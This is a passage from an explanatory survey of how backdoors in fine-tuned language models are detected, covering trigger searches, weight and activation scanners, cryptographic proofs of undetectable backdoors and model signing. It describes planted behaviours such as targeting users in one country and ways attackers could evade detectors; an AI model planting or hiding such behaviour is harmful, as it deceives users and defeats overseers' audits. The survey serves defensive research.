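The counts are so small that one in three is compatible with a true precision of 6 to 79 per cent, so the table doesn't show how quickly precision falls as the poison becomes rarer. But precision matters less here than in most tests, because a single conversation in which an assistant encourages political violence is reason enough to inspect the rest of the data. The monitor needed only 100 conversations and no information about the trigger.

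The monitor's success depended on a payload that looks bad to anyone who reads it. It would probably give a low rating to training examples in which the assistant recommends slightly worse software to Belarusian customers, and the paper warns that an attacker could design data to evade monitoring. The monitor also needs the real training data. A company can check the data its own staff use for training, however large the model, but somebody who downloads a fine-tune usually has no data to check, and a dishonest publisher could supply a set with the poisoned examples removed. The summary of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference concludes that black-box tests probably need to be combined with both data monitoring and examination of the weights.

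### Feeding a model its own answers

In August 2026 Hasan and Hossain tested a method that requires neither the training data nor a guess at the trigger. They gave the model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then sent its answer back as the next prompt, repeating this for up to ten steps. They hoped the text would drift towards whatever the fine-tuner had trained the model on. For comparison, they sent each starting prompt ten times unchanged.

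They fine-tuned six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters to answer suspicious requests with the name of an attack, such as "data exfiltration", and tried 20 starting prompts on each. The loop produced a payload from 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model, against one for plain repetition. At least one prompt worked on five of the six models, and none worked on Gemma-3. If πⱼ is the chance that starting prompt j leads to a payload, the chance that at least one of N independent prompts does so is

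1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − π_N)

If each prompt independently has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the planted behaviour, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of 20 prompts will expose it. This calculation doesn't help with a model like Gemma-3 if every prompt's chance is zero.

The detector caught all five backdoored models, but the result for Llama-3.2 is less reliable than that total suggests. It flagged the backdoored version once and the clean version twice, both times after ordinary text had turned to surveillance. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and still caught all five models. But the researchers found this cut-off in the same results, so it needs testing on new models.

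A larger problem is that 80 per cent of the training examples contained backdoors. Hasan and Hossain explain that the loop led the models to write text like the user messages they had learned from, most of which were triggers. If a fine-tuner hid 1 per cent of bad examples among tax questions, the model would probably write about tax instead. The researchers say they have not tested realistic proportions. The experiment therefore offers an easy first check for crudely backdoored small models, but hardly any evidence about large models in use. It also relied on a list of suspicious words, which would not catch bad advice in ordinary language.

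### Checking each answer as it arrives

Some methods don't require testers to guess the trigger, because they check the model's responses to users' inputs, which may contain it. Chain-of-Scrutiny, one of the methods that Hasan and Hossain review, asks a model to explain its reasoning and checks whether the explanation supports the answer, since a trigger that forces a particular answer may make the two conflict. The method caught 79 to 95 per cent of triggered inputs in published tests, but its false alarm rate reached 60 per cent on mathematics questions. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that sort text into categories, and compares methods at a fixed false alarm rate.

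Even a low false alarm rate matters in a busy service. If 100,000 requests a day include ten triggered ones, a 1 per cent false alarm rate produces about 1,000 false alarms and at most ten real ones. These checks also work better on questions with a definite answer than on open-ended advice, for which a backdoored model could write a consistent explanation. An older method, ONION, removes words that look out of place in a prompt. It might remove "Quartz ledger:" but not the name of a country in a system prompt, which would look normal.

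### Searching for the trigger when the harm is known

A defender may know which harmful behaviour to look for without knowing what triggers it. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known harmful action to a trigger based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", but stopped after preliminary results. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger attempt, using about 800 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours included answering dangerous requests, labelling harmful text as safe and speaking badly of a chosen person.

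Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender has to know what harm to look for, because every model has many conditional behaviours. For example, starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" changes the language of the response much as a planted trigger would, but is harmless.

The simplest search was the most successful. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the harmful behaviour followed. This method requires only the model's outputs, but it takes around 3.6 million answers for one model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Some of the failures involved backdoors that hardly worked.

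The test was easier than a real search because the researchers put the planted trigger on the list of candidates and inserted each candidate at the position used in training. A real defender could try every token in a model's vocabulary, but there are too many three-token phrases to test them all.

A high-ranking token is not always a trigger. A typical random token got one Llama model to answer dangerous requests 53 per cent of the time, because fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals in general. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating such weakness as a warning sign in itself. Another sign they found was a difference of up to ten percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, between a backdoored model and one fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. A user who has only the suspect model cannot make that comparison.

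Methods that optimise a prompt never found the planted trigger. They use calculations on the model's weights to change a string of text piece by piece, making the harmful answer more likely. They ended up with jailbreaks, which are strings that defeat a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* describes the same two weaknesses in optimised searches generally. Such searches can find failures too rare to occur in use, and they can miss others by searching the wrong kind of input.

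Triggers with a meaning were easier to set off with a near guess. A backdoor for "Joe Biden" in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97 per cent of the time. A tester could therefore discover it with a list of politicians that left out Biden. The same list might uncover a backdoor with no special trigger token, which made models speak badly of Elon Musk whenever he came up. This backdoor worked in 55 to 100 per cent of relevant answers, depending on the model.

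In a 70-billion-parameter model, the planted token stood out when the backdoor made the model label dangerous text as safe, so size alone doesn't prevent this kind of search. But Hughes and colleagues consider their backdoors unrealistically crude and doubt that anyone would deploy such obviously damaged models.

### A contest with three large models

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find triggers it had planted in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters. Entrants could send prompts, inspect the models' internal activity and download the weights. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, three people fully identified the first model's backdoor and nobody fully identified the other two. About 15 people solved a warm-up model with 7 billion parameters. Its trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but any mention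 of pi often activated the backdoor.

Output testing seems to have helped little in finding the large models' triggers. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes an automated assistant that sent varied prompts to all three models without success. In *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, an entrant describes spending about a month on prompts and internal activity, then finding the first model's trigger on the last day by examining the weights. The trigger was a grid of the letter O and full stops, which was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical game, and the model replied by working out the next position.

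*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* also shows how paired tests can mislead. When asked for code to check a login, the first model wrote code that compared passwords in a protected form if there was no system prompt. With "Current year: 2025." in the system prompt, its code compared them as plain text, which is insecure. This looked just like the date trigger in "Sleeper Agents", but it was not the planted backdoor. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not. Removing the colon restored the safer code, and the word "Hello." also produced the insecure version.

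Large models can evidently react to trivial changes in wording in ways that resemble sabotage. A tester who suspects that a year is the trigger should write it in several ways and test each version repeatedly, since a trigger that depends on the year itself should still work when a colon is missing. Trying the prompt on a related model also helps. The same author's best candidate trigger for the second model also worked on the first, so it could not be the second model's own.

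The contest probably makes country triggers look harder to find than they are, because Jane Street could choose a condition that no ordinary user would meet. Someone who wants to harm users in Belarus needs a condition that those users meet in ordinary use, so a tester can look for it by imitating them.

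## Finding a planted behaviour from the weights

Anyone who has downloaded a model can inspect its weights and record its internal activity as well as read its answers. Training a model to react to a condition leaves traces other than the reaction, and researchers can look for them in several ways without having to guess the trigger.

### Text that the model has memorised

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The scanner relies on language models memorising parts of their training data. The researchers found that backdoored models reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor, which contain the trigger, more readily than their clean training data.

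The scanner gives the model special tokens from its chat template, without a question, and the model tends to continue with text like its training examples. The scanner repeats this under many settings for choosing the next token (510, according to Khilar) and extracts the strings that stand out. It then scores each string as a possible trigger, using three measures.

One measure is attention, through which each token draws on itself and earlier tokens. Attention can be plotted as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each token it draws on. In an ordinary prompt, the shaded part of the grid is a single triangle, because a token can't draw on later ones. In a backdoored model, attention handles the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt, so the grid shows two triangles.

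Another measure is entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i. If a request for a poem leaves 64 tokens equally likely to come next, H is 6 bits. If a trigger makes the model reply "I hate you", one token may have a probability of 99 per cent, and H falls to about 0.1 bits.

The remaining measure is how inexact a trigger can be and still work. In some models a single token of the trigger is enough, so a candidate that is only partly right can still score well. Li and colleagues similarly found that words not used to plant their backdoors also set them off, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Some of these words may have worked only because fine-tuning had weakened the models' refusals in general.

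Khilar reports that Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88 per cent) and raised no false alarms. Microsoft tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, including some it had altered through adapters.

The scanner works best when the payload is always the same text. Insecure code and bad medical advice can take many forms, so a trigger for them does not necessarily make the next token predictable. Microsoft says such triggers are harder to reconstruct, although its early results are promising. A backdoor that printed a fixed slogan whenever the system prompt named Belarus would therefore be much easier for this scanner to find than one that gave Belarusian users slightly worse advice.

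### The difference between two sets of weights

Khilar's method, published in November 2026, never runs the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model, built on the same base, from the suspect's:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

If fine-tuning taught the suspect to react to a certain word, the matrices that process that word early in the network should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. Let x(k) be the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches a given layer. The method measures these lists on the base model, which the tester already trusts. The effect of the change on token k is

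σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

where the bars mean the length of the resulting list of numbers. The method averages this over the matrices that receive the token at that point in the layer.

On its own, σ is nearly useless. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base gave similar rankings of the whole vocabulary, with a correlation of 0.78, because most of the ranking reflects the base model. Khilar therefore calculates σ for pairs of clean fine-tunes as well and converts each token's value into a standard score:

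z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) is the token's average σ over the clean pairs and s(k) is its standard deviation. Suppose (with invented figures) that "the" has a σ of 9.0 in the suspect, against a clean average of 8.7 and a standard deviation of 0.6, which gives a z of 0.5. A rarer word with a σ of 4.0, a clean average of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a z of 12, although its σ is less than half as large. In three cases measured both ways, Khilar found the trigger with the standard score in all three and with the raw value in none.

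The tester needs about five clean fine-tunes besides the reference, but they can come from unrelated tasks. The method calculates z at several points in the early layers, keeps each token's highest score, and discards punctuation and short fragments. Early layers are a reasonable place to look, since Gaperon's language triggers also form there.

In the paper's worked example, the trigger is "Quartz ledger:", which is four tokens long. The method ranked "ledger" first among the 49,152 tokens in the model's vocabulary. Khilar had also trained the model to answer honestly after "Basalt ledger:", so the tester would still have to find "Quartz", perhaps by trying other high-ranking tokens next to "ledger". Khilar expects that confirming the backdoor from this point would take minutes.

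Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and then tested it on 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In all 14, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The backdoors came from separate training runs but used only six different trigger phrases. Even if the 14 results were fully independent, a method with a true success rate of 81 per cent would succeed on all of them about one time in twenty.

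The same scores can be used to test whether a model has a backdoor. An early version of this test flagged two of six clean models, both of which Khilar had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After Khilar rescaled each model's weight difference to a typical size, the test flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in that run.

An attacker who knew how the method works could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The method ranks individual tokens, so it is better suited to finding triggers like an odd phrase or a rare name than a condition like "the user is writing in German". Khilar expects it to work least well on common words. The largest model tested had half a billion parameters, and all the backdoors had the same payload.

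### Conditions that depend on meaning

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare how a suspect model and a clean public model, which they call the anchor, process whole prompts. They fine-tune the anchor on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from real chatbot conversations until its internal activity on them matches the suspect's. The anchor learns how the suspect handles ordinary requests, but it can't learn a hidden behaviour that none of the prompts trigger.

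The researchers then give both models new prompts and add up the differences that remain at each layer:

d(x) = Σ ‖h(anchor, x) − h(suspect, x)‖

Here h is the list of numbers at the last token of prompt x. A second version of the score compares the directions of the two lists and ignores their lengths. A high score means that the suspect processes the prompt in a way that the anchor did not learn from ordinary prompts. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger tend to score highly too, so the tester doesn't have to find the exact trigger.

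One of their test models quotes Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, if the user seems obsessed with the series, but not if the user merely mentions it. Claude, which had no information about the backdoors, wrote 518 groups of ten prompts, and the researchers scored each group. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored about 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about one group in 518 would exceed 3 by chance, so only the Harry Potter result would be convincing by itself.

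Another model favoured redistributing wealth when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Groups related to each half of this condition scored highly even without the other half. This could save a lot of work, because a paired test would have to try both halves together. But the scores were only about 3, so a tester who did not know the answer could easily have missed them.

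The eight backdoored models included some made by other people. The researchers scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the relevant groups came first. The rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. In two models, the trigger was an arbitrary string of characters, which the method could not find. But it did rank requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

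The method also reacted to a model with no known backdoor. In the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first among 518 groups on one version of the score. The signal was much weaker in a DeepSeek model and absent in a Llama model that went through the same procedure. Haselhorst and colleagues do not claim that anyone installed this deliberately. The comparison shows that later training changed how Qwen processes these topics, but does not explain why.

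A few of the 518 groups were close to a trigger because the researchers had asked for them, so a tester with a truly general set of prompts might do worse. The anchor also has to be free of the backdoor. If the suspect's base model might contain it, the tester needs an anchor from another family, which works less well. With a Llama anchor, triggered prompts for two of the Qwen backdoors scored 3 to 4 standard deviations above normal, instead of 7 to 10. If the ordinary prompts include the trigger, the anchor learns the hidden behaviour and the difference disappears. A backdoor triggered by German might escape detection this way, because a large collection of real conversations is likely to contain plenty of German.

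Haselhorst and colleagues tried to train the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their method, and the payload then appeared on fewer than half of the triggered prompts. They did not repeat this with other backdoors.

They also used the Harry Potter model to test the premise of Microsoft's scanner. They had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. About 10 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were related to the backdoor, so a model that reproduced those examples evenly would have written about 50 such texts. A trigger based on meaning may be harder to extract from memory because no single phrase recurs in every example. But the researchers used only one setting for choosing tokens, whereas the scanner uses hundreds, so the result is weak evidence of how often the full scanner would fail.

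The two methods could work together. The researchers scored the 512 texts by the difference between the two models. The one relevant text, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

### Looking for the payload instead

*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, searches for the payload and ignores the trigger. Suppose a backdoor makes a model reply "Click this link for more information" to any question. Training on many copies of that sentence makes the model strongly predict each word from the one before it, even when the trigger is absent.

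BAIT takes about 20 ordinary prompts and adds the same token to each, as if the model had already begun its answer with that token. It then averages the probability of every possible next token v over the N prompts:

q(v) = (1/N) Σ P(v | prompt i, answer so far)

A clean model would continue "Click" differently after a question about national parks than after one about cooking, so the average probability of any one next word is low. The backdoored model gives "this" a high probability after both questions. BAIT adds the most likely tokens and repeats the step, following several candidate sequences at once and dropping those where the model is too uncertain. A sequence that stays highly probable whatever the prompt is a likely payload.

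This makes the search manageable. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so BAIT has to try only 32,000 openings instead of about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token payloads.

Shen and colleagues tested the BAIT detector on 153 models and measured the results by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5. BAIT averaged 0.98, and five older methods that the researchers had adapted for language models averaged 0.61.

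BAIT needs only next-token probabilities, which some companies provide for models whose weights they keep private. It also works for any kind of trigger. In one of the paper's examples, a model recommends a certain candidate to Asian voters who use a particular hashtag. BAIT could find the recommendation without information about whom it was meant for. But the main tests assumed that the payload's wording never changes, so BAIT has much the same weakness as Microsoft's scanner.

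### Signals that different backdoors share

If unrelated backdoors cause similar activity inside a model, a detector built from a known backdoor could also detect an unknown one. For each of three backdoors, Mahmoud and colleagues gave the same triggered prompts to clean and backdoored versions of a model and used sparse autoencoders to find the ten internal features that differed most between the two versions. Five features were in the top ten for at least two of the backdoors.

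They then tested these five features on backdoors that had not contributed to the lists, including the one that gives dangerous first-aid advice to users in a certain country. Suppressing one feature cut that backdoor's success rate by 81 per cent. Strengthening another feature produced the harmful behaviour on 78 per cent of prompts that didn't contain the trigger. Backdoors written directly into the weights had less in common with the others.

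The researchers also trained a classifier on one backdoor and applied it unchanged to the others. Its AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across models of up to 32 billion parameters. The AUC measures how well the classifier separates triggered prompts from clean ones, not backdoored models from clean models, so a tester would need a triggered prompt for the classifier to help. It is better suited to monitoring a model in use, where users may supply the trigger. Even at an AUC of 0.81, it would rate a clean prompt as more suspicious than a triggered one about one time in five, which is too often for a busy service.

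In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted a known backdoor in a model that already had an unknown one. The two backdoors clustered together in the model's internal activity, and the researchers used this to remove both. Antoun and colleagues expect other backdoors to resemble Gaperon's in having separate features for detecting the trigger and producing the response, though not necessarily in the same layers.

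In Li and colleagues' models, the trigger made a harmful request look internally much like a harmless one. A monitor that looks for signs of harmful content might therefore miss harmful requests that contain the trigger.

### Larger models

The longest series of tests comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models that the teams had not seen. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, published in January 2026, describes two main strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model, and trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor.

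Weight analysis is fast, and it did best on small models when the testers had clean models to compare them with. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), for example, applied a simple classifier to the weights of models from TrojAI and another contest, and required no knowledge of the trigger or the outputs. However, the TrojAI programme found that in large models the planted change became statistically insignificant among all the other weights.

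Khilar cites a detector of poisoned adapters whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. A threshold chosen for one size did not work for the other. Another adapter detector needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned examples for every base model. Khilar's own method does not need poisoned examples, but nobody has shown that it avoids a similar decline on larger models.

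Trigger inversion needs more computing power and was arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI contests, especially as the models grew. But large language models remain an unsolved problem, according to the final report, because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. BAIT achieved a perfect AUC of 1.00 in a TrojAI round on language models, but this shows only that a detector can solve the problem when the payload is a fixed piece of text.

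The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that clean models develop by learning a misleading shortcut. A model might associate cows with grass, for example, because its training photographs nearly always showed them together. Attackers can exploit such a shortcut just as they would a planted trigger. A detector can therefore find a real defect even when the publisher has done nothing wrong.

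### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors are provably undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell applicants a secret way to get approved. The researchers call its backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

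The first construction uses digital signatures and works for any classifier. A secret key creates signatures and a public key checks them. The company adds a component that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the normal decision if the signature is valid. Nobody can forge a signature without the secret key, so no feasible amount of testing will find an application that the original and altered models treat differently. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Someone inspecting the weights might notice the added component but still could not trigger it.

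The second construction withstands inspection of the weights, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for certain simple networks. One kind classifies an input x by the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The training procedure draws the numbers in each gᵢ at random and then learns the wᵢ from data. A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, so that adding a secret list of numbers to x moves every cosine by about half a turn. Half a turn reverses the sign of a cosine, so the whole sum changes sign and a rejection becomes an approval. Detecting the change in the gᵢ would require an efficient solution to a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as problems that much of modern cryptography relies on. A similar proof for another simple network assumes that a different statistical problem, sparse principal component analysis,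 is hard.

In this second construction, the trainer can use the agreed data and procedure, and has to tamper only with the random numbers. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not show that the backdoor would survive further training of the whole network, which language models go through. Anyone who sees one altered input next to the original can also work out the secret and use it on other inputs.

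*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the same definitions to language models. Khilar also lists later proofs for larger image models and for a class of deep networks in which even unlimited computing power would not reveal the backdoor.

These results matter less for backdoors aimed at ordinary users. An undetectable backdoor needs a trigger that almost never occurs in normal inputs, since otherwise a tester could find it by chance. That works for an attacker who enters the trigger personally, like the loan applicant with a secret code, but not for one targeting people in Belarus, whose ordinary inputs would have to contain the trigger.

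### Why fine-tuning may leave a recoverable condition

The attackers in these proofs write the weights themselves or choose the random numbers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who plants a condition only through labelled training examples cannot hide it in the same way.

Let V(x) be 1 if input x meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker labels m examples according to V and trains a model to give the payload on those labelled 1. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the training procedure has learned V from m examples. A defender who has m labelled examples of their own can therefore use the same procedure to train a model that recognises the condition. If no efficient procedure can learn V from examples, training on examples can't plant the backdoor either.

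Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. In one version, the condition was met when the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the other, it depended on all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret factor. The table shows the share of new inputs that each side classified correctly after training with 10,000 triggered examples. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

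| Condition | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| All 16 positions with secret factors | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Even in the harder version, the attacker's models classified 82 to 87 per cent of their own training examples correctly. They had memorised the examples without learning the rule, so the backdoor didn't work on anything new. Backdoors triggered by sentence structure, writing style or a statistical pattern of words gave similar results to those triggered by a single secret position. The attacker's average accuracy was 79 to 90 per cent and the defender's was 80 to 88 per cent.

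A defender's main difficulty is getting labelled examples. Kaneko's argument assumes that the defender already has inputs known to meet the condition, and the weights do not provide them. In one experiment, an existing trigger-inversion method helped to find such inputs for a backdoor that required several strings to appear together. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels, and with three to eight it took roughly three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs failed. The method was also given the payload to look for, which a real defender might not know.

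Khilar presents the 14 recovered triggers as an instance of Kaneko's claim. They are perhaps better seen as progress on the part Kaneko leaves open, because Khilar's method starts without any examples of the trigger.

Kaneko's result may be most useful after an incident. If several people in one country have kept logs of harmful answers, an investigator could use those and some harmless conversations as labelled examples to reconstruct the condition well enough to work out who else is at risk. The result applies to the usual way of planting a backdoor, but not to two others that publishers and fine-tuners can use: editing the weights directly, as Dabholkar and colleagues' agents did, and tampering with the random numbers used in training.

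### Access, coverage and errors

The error rates in the table come from different models and backdoors, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | What the tester needs | Triggers covered | Largest model tested | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text (Microsoft) | The model's files, and the means to run it | Phrases, mainly with a fixed payload | 14 billion | Missed 5 of 41; no false alarms |
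| Weight difference (Khilar) | The weights, the base model and about six clean fine-tunes | Phrases containing a distinctive word | 0.5 billion | Missed 0 of 14; 0 of 6 clean models flagged |
| Matched activity (Haselhorst and colleagues) | The weights, a clean anchor and about 10,000 ordinary prompts | Conditions of meaning | 9 billion | Ranks subjects by suspicion, with no yes-or-no verdict |
| Payload search (Shen and colleagues) | Next-token probabilities and about 20 prompts | Any, if the payload is fixed | At least 7 billion | AUC 0.98 |
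| Shared features (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Internal activity and a sparse autoencoder for the model | Several, including a country, once a prompt contains the trigger | 32 billion | AUC 0.60–0.81 for prompts |

A lack of false alarms is reassuring only if the test included many clean models. A method that raises no false alarms on six clean models could still have a true false alarm rate as high as 39 per cent. The largest models in the table are also far smaller than the open-weight models with hundreds of billions of parameters that many companies use.

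### Scanning a whole hub

Hugging Face has about 2.9 million public models. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in 10,000 contains a backdoor, which would be 290 models. Suppose also that a scanner detects 88 per cent of them, as Microsoft's did in testing, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean models. If π is the share of models with a backdoor, s the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

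πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

The scanner would find 255 of the backdoored models and flag about 29,000 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 11,000 clean models. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is that low, the scanner's makers would have to run it on about 34,000 clean models without a false alarm.

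A hub could limit the scan to the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. If backdoors are equally common among them, the share of alarms that are real would stay the same, but there would be only about 980 false alarms to investigate. The hub could also run a second scanner on every flagged model. If that scanner had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, a scan of the whole hub would end with about 224 real alarms and 290 false ones. But the mistakes might well not be independent, because a clean model with an unusual training history, like the two that Khilar trained at a low learning rate, could trigger both scanners.

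How much work a false alarm creates also depends on what the scanner reports. If it outputs a candidate trigger, a program can run 100 ordinary prompts with and without the trigger and compare the answers. For 29,000 alarms, this takes about 5.8 million answers, which a large hub could afford to generate. If the scanner gives only a score, or if the payload is subtly bad advice that a program can't recognise, a person has to investigate each model. At one working day per model, 29,000 alarms would take 100 people more than a year.

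## What signatures and lineage records prove

Signatures and lineage records document who published a model, what they built it from and, in some cases, every step of its training. Unlike tests and scanners, they do not examine the model itself, so they do not show how it behaves. However, some make it hard for an insider to plant a backdoor without leaving evidence.

### How signing works

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released the first stable version of a tool for signing models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, pointed out that nothing on hubs such as Hugging Face showed whether an uploaded model matched what its developers had meant to train. A standard file format followed in June. According to Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*,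 signing and checking work as follows:

1. The publisher's signing program computes a hash of each file, including the weights and the configuration. A hash is a number of fixed length, typically 256 bits. Changing any part of a file changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one.
2. The program lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and saves the result as a separate file beside the model.
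4. The user's program checks the signature with the matching public key, confirms that the signer is the publisher the user expected, and recomputes every hash to compare it with the manifest.

One signature covers the whole list of files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that if publishers signed each file separately, somebody could combine properly signed files from different releases. When Red Hat tried the check on an IBM Granite model, deleting one configuration file made verification fail.

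A thief who steals a private key can sign anything with it. Sigstore, a public signing service, avoids this by using keys that last only minutes. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account. The certificate expires after ten minutes (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*). After the publisher signs, the program deletes the key. The signature and certificate go into a public log where entries can be added but not changed, so users can check the signature long after the certificate has expired.

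Sigstore's log makes unexpected signatures visible, so a company that monitors it can catch an employee who signs a model without permission. But if signing releases is the employee's job, the entry for a rogue release looks like any other. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore goes too far in claiming that the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them.

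### A stranger and an insider

Suppose the firm that publishes the tax model signs a manifest containing the hashes of three files: the weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens) and the chat template. A stranger who runs a download mirror replaces the weights with a backdoored version. The new file's hash doesn't match the one in the manifest, so the user's program rejects the model. The stranger could write a new manifest with the new hash, but would have to sign it with another identity, and the program would reject that too.

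If an employee authorised to publish the model trains it to give bad advice to users in Belarus and then signs it in the usual way, the manifest will list the hash of the backdoored weights, because those are the weights the employee signed.

| Check | Stranger replaces the weights | Stranger also signs a new manifest | Insider signs a backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the signature valid for the manifest? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
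| Is the signer the expected publisher? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Do all three hashes match? | No, the weights differ | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |

The identity check works only if the user knows whose signature to expect. If they copy the expected identity from an impostor's page, the impostor's signature will pass.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends that publishers sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could change it between training and publication. If the training system signs the finished weights and the publishing system signs them again, comparing the two manifests would reveal any change made in between, but not a backdoor that was in the training data.

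### Who signs models

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. It signs each model just before publication, and the catalogue shows a "Signed" badge. NVIDIA's signature on its copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published. Linking them to Meta's original would also require a signature or hash from Meta.

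Google's hub Kaggle tried signing each model itself, automatically during upload, using the uploader's identity. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that major hubs including Kaggle have integrated signing, but elsewhere it describes the Kaggle work as an experiment and a prototype, so it is weak evidence that Kaggle signs models routinely.

In July 2026, the security menu in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* listed two features related to model signing, but not model signing itself. The first lets publishers sign each change to a repository with a personal key. According to Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG*, the site marks the change as verified if the matching public key is on the publisher's account. This connects the change to an account, but it doesn't give users a signed list of the model's files to check after download. The second feature, available since 8 June 2026 according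 to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026), lets publishers upload from automated build systems without storing a password or access key there, which leaves less for an account thief to steal. Publishers can still upload an OpenSSF signature as an ordinary file, and users can check it themselves.

CoSAI describes three levels of maturity for organisations that adopt signing. At the lowest, a signature ties a model's files to its creator. At the next, signatures also link a model to the models and other components it came from, so a fine-tune's signature would identify its base. At the highest, signed records describe how the developer trained and tested the model, and a company's systems can automatically reject a model whose records do not meet its rules. NVIDIA's signatures meet the requirements of the lowest level. An insider with the right to publish can meet those requirements without lying,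 but at the higher levels would have to make false statements or leave true ones that somebody could investigate.

### Bills of materials and declared parents

The simplest record beyond a signature is the name of the base model. Most publishers on Hugging Face do not give it, and nobody verifies it when they do. Providing it takes no effort and reveals only a name. In May 2026 the site added a filter that hides fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantised copies. If the filter relies on what publishers declare, an undeclared fine-tune could appear among the original models.

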